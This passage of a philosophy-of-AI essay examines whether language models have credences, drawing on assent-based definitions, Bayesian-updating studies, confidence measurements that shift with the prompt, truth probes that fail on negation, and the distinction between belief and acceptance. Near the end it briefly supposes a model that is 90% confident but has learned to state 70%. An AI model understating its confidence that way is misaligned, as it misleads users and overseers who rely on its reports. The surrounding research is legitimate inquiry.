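When a model is asked "Is it the case that p?", as(p) is the total probability it gives to answers that assent, and ds(p) is the total it gives to answers that dissent. Its credence in p is as(p)/(as(p) + ds(p)). Suppose a model gives 0.48 to "Yes", 0.06 to other forms of assent, 0.17 to "No", 0.01 to other forms of dissent, and 0.28 to everything else. Its credence is 0.54/0.72, or 0.75. Counting only "Yes" and "No" gives 0.74, and Hofweber and colleagues think this shortcut may be good enough in practice.

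The definition uses the probabilities directly, so it avoids the problem of sampling. It still needs a fixed temperature, and the one used in training is again the natural choice.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers. They treat "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the model's own state. They regard a mismatch between the comment and the credence as a failure of rationality, and we couldn't check for one if the comment helped to determine the credence. This reading is plausible for "I am quite sure", but much less so for "probably not". Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "Probably not", 0.08 to "Yes" and 0.02 to "No". The formula ignores the hedge and gives the model a credence of 0.80 in something it nearly always calls unlikely. It seems more likely that the formula has measured the wrong thing than that the model expresses itself badly.

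Rewording also remains a problem. The definition assigns credences to propositions, but a prompt contains a sentence, and two sentences that express the same proposition may yield 0.75 and 0.65. Negation causes less trouble. If a model's credences in a proposition and its denial are 0.75 and 0.45, Hofweber and colleagues say that it has both credences and is irrational. They limit the definition to what they call revealed belief, because it fails for a model that lies.

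In their view, only some models ought to be coherent. A belief is defective if it is false, but the standard in pre-training is to match text that often contradicts itself. A model with only ordinary pre-training therefore generally has no beliefs and need not be coherent, but fine-tuning for truthfulness can change both.

For models that aim at truth, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a proposition and 0.5 in its denial. The squared errors, on which the Brier score is based, add up to 0.34 if the proposition is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce these totals to 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whichever propositions are true.

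### Do the numbers change as Bayes' rule requires?

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied small models trained on an artificial language with 200 names, in which every sentence states how one named thing ranks against another. Each model's degrees of belief conflicted with one another even though its training text was consistent. A fairly simple further process, in which the models trained on texts they had generated themselves expressing their provisional beliefs, made their degrees of belief more coherent. The models also began to adjust related beliefs to new evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

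Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested ordinary language models that had only been pre-trained. In one example, the text ends "My favourite author is", and they compared the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" with and without an earlier sentence, "I prefer reading social observers." In a separate run, they put the author first and measured the probability of the preference. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires that

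change in the log odds of c₁ over c₂ = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides of this equation over 6,460 comparisons in ten subject categories. They also calculated the slope of the actual changes against the required ones, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Changes in the right direction |
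|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models did better, and the coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. But the coefficient is itself a correlation and ignores scale, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. The slopes show that these models moved less than half as far as they should. If the evidence is four times as likely on one candidate as on the other, even odds should become a probability of 0.80, but with a slope of 0.48 they become 0.66. Imran and colleagues suspect that the low slopes are related to the evidence sentences being much less likely than the names.

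These probabilities are at most credences about an unidentified speaker, and a table of how often each author occurs with each preference would satisfy Bayes' rule exactly. Imran and colleagues doubt that token probabilities are a good guide to the beliefs relevant to action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient separately to the beliefs a model states and to those measured with a probe, so the two measures can be compared on the same evidence.

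Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested six models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about real events from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each question had at least 100 human forecasts, and pairing the questions with news reports gave 1,613 test cases. The models gave a forecast before and after seeing the news. Yuan and colleagues compared the change with the change in the human forecast, because the final outcome does not show what it was reasonable to expect at the time.

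The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the humans' in 21% to 35% of cases. There were three possibilities (up, down and no change), so random guessing would have matched a third of the time. When Yuan and colleagues asked three of the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best one matched the humans 49% of the time. Giving it all the earlier news as well reduced this to 44%.

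Part of the poor result may come from the scale. The models gave their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, while any movement in the human forecast counted as a change, so a small rise in a model's confidence might not have registered. But the models' token probabilities did no better, even though Yuan and colleagues ignored small changes in those. All six models are small, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest current models. They do show that a model can often identify which way the evidence points without its supposed credences moving that way.

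### The same answer in a different prompt

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed only the method of measurement. They asked five models questions from four datasets, requesting a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and computed the average probability of the answer's tokens after different pieces of text. This probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

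Some of this difference probably has nothing to do with confidence. After a bare question, a model may be about to write a full sentence, so the words "David Fincher" are unlikely to come first even if it is certain of the fact. An instruction to give only a short guess makes those words more likely. Consistent with this, Kim and Kang found that most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and little from moving the place where the answer begins.

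The instruction also changed how the numbers ranked the answers, not just their scale. The chance that a correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the equivalent figure for stated confidence was 0.70. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed which measure was better calibrated. When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the prompt affected ranking much less, and the same measure always ranked the answers better. This is a reason to use questions with a fixed set of answers, as the Minimal Assent Connection does.

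Stated confidence also depended on wording. On one dataset, the models gave a correct answer 0.114 more confidence when Kim and Kang wrote it in its standard form rather than as a less common alias. Across all the datasets, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. A credence should stay the same when only the name in the sentence changes, at least if the model knows that both names refer to the same thing.

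### Probes and the word "not"

Training a probe rewards the probe, not the network, for producing accurate probabilities. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023) compares the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinions.

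They also tested whether probes worked on negated statements. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, a language model, for statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested them on scientific facts and on similar statements with a "not" added, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer of the model | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on negated facts | Accuracy on negated facts after further training |
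|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

Even after further training on the original facts and negated statements about companies, the probes did little better than chance. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have classified roughly 18% of the negated facts correctly, so these probes were not simply insensitive to it. They detected something that correlated with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

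Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method from Burns and colleagues that trains a probe for coherence, without labels showing which statements are true. The probe's readings for a statement and its negation have to add up to about 1 and differ from each other. The probes' readings were coherent in this sense, but the probes classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly. At the last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, because the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

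Later probes did better. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites, and when the language model was larger. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets, so the successful probes detected more than how likely each sentence was. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

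*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that how well a probe generalises also depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalised well. One explanation is that the early layers represent whether the rest of the sentence is true, and later layers apply the negation. If so, an early reading is at most part of a credence in the whole sentence.

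### How much incoherence is too much?

People are incoherent too. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which violates the probability axioms.

People also change their minds too little. The psychologist Ward Edwards described a task in which one bag holds 70% red chips and another holds 30%, and someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones from one of them. The probability that it is the mostly red bag is then 0.97, but people typically say between 0.7 and 0.8. In log odds, they make about 25% to 40% of the required change, which is slightly worse than the slopes that Imran and colleagues found for language models. Few philosophers conclude from such results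 that people have no credences.

Different answers to differently worded questions can be coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann mention that economists have replied to some of Tversky and Kahneman's other results by saying that participants may have treated the wording as evidence. A language model can likewise treat the question "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" as a sign that somebody may doubt it.

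For a functionalist, a single internal state that guides all of a model's inferences can still be a credence even if the model's reports of it vary. But if the inferences themselves use 0.75 for a proposition and 0.45 for its denial, the states don't combine as credences should.

Teleosemantics allows more incoherence, because a mechanism can have a function even if it often fails to perform it. Two states can therefore contradict each other and both keep their contents. But if, as Tang's objections suggest, something other than the theory of content has to determine the degree, incoherence still counts against calling the states' numbers degrees of belief.

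On Dennett's account, incoherence matters when it spoils prediction. If rewording moves a model's number between 0.65 and 0.75, "about 70% confident" is still a useful description. But the change of prompt moved Kim and Kang's token probabilities from an average of 0.15 to 0.73, and when a number shifts that much, we can predict very little from that number alone about what the model will do in a new context.

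Herrmann and Levinstein read the radical interpreters Davidson and Lewis as setting a stricter requirement, that a system must be coherent to have any beliefs at all. But an interpreter can often remove an apparent conflict by changing what she takes the numbers to be about. For example, she could take the 0.15 as the model's estimate of how a reply will begin, and look elsewhere for its credence about the film.

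### Different credences in different contexts

Some conflicts may be real and still follow a pattern. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions, so he didn't notice that they couldn't all be true. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo defend a fragmentation view of belief, on which a person's beliefs are divided into sets that different contexts bring into use.

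A language model might likewise have a credence of 0.9 that a program contains a fault when a user asks about it, and 0.6 when it is editing the program. Two credences describe the model better than one unreliable credence if each is stable within its context and predicts what the model does there. If new evidence, such as a failed test, raises the credence that guides editing but doesn't change the model's answers to the user, the two credences are at least partly separate.

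The number of fragments has to stay small, because an interpreter who gives the model a new credence for every wording can fit any set of answers but cannot predict the next one. For Kim and Kang's results, the interpreter would first have to correct for the instruction's effect on how replies begin, and then check whether any stable difference remains.

### Belief and acceptance

A state can also change with context because it is what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true for a particular purpose. He distinguishes this from belief. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital has evidence that a patient has a 5% chance of being allergic to penicillin. When it recommends a drug, it should treat the patient as allergic, because a mistake could be fatal. When it estimates how many patients on the ward have the allergy, it should add only 0.05 for this patient.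 The agent accepts that the patient is allergic when it recommends a drug, but its credence in the allergy is low in both cases.

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes cannot tell belief from acceptance. An acceptance can affect a model's output, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it can pass most of the tests that researchers use for belief. Unlike an acceptance, which depends on what is at stake, a belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. A probe trained to label sentences as true or false tests neither property. Friedman and Duede think that probes would have similar trouble detecting fragmented belief.

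They therefore want researchers to start with behaviour in varied contexts, and suggest changing a model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can still see. In their example from neuroscience, researchers studying weakly electric fish had used electrical signals that covered the whole fish. The researchers realised that prey produce much narrower signals only when they watched the fish hunt. They then applied narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

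This is a good argument against relying on a probe tested in only one kind of context. It is a weaker argument against probes in general, because researchers can read the same internal state while they vary the evidence and the stakes. Friedman and Duede allow for this. They say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, and they want to combine work on mechanisms with work on behaviour.

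Behaviour alone can't settle a model's credences, because the same choices can fit many combinations of credences and values. Stated probabilities are ambiguous too. A model that always outputs "70%" might be 70% confident, or it might be 90% confident and have learned to understate its confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt or missing from it, so no prompt can guarantee a response that shows what the model really thinks.

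The hospital agent shows how the two kinds of evidence could work together. Suppose researchers have found an internal state that seems to encode the probability of an allergy and have shown that it guides the agent's decisions. They read this state while the agent recommends a drug and again while it counts allergies. Then they keep the evidence about the allergy the same and tell the agent that a safe antidote is available, so a mistake would do little harm.

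| What the state is | When recommending a drug | When counting allergies | When recommending a drug, with an antidote available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single credence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| An acceptance | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| One of two fragmented credences | For example, 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The agent might make the same recommendations in all three cases. It could avoid penicillin when a mistake might be fatal and prescribe it when there is an antidote, whether its credence was 0.05 or 0.30. The researchers could tell the cases apart from the internal readings, but only because they had changed the purpose and the stakes.
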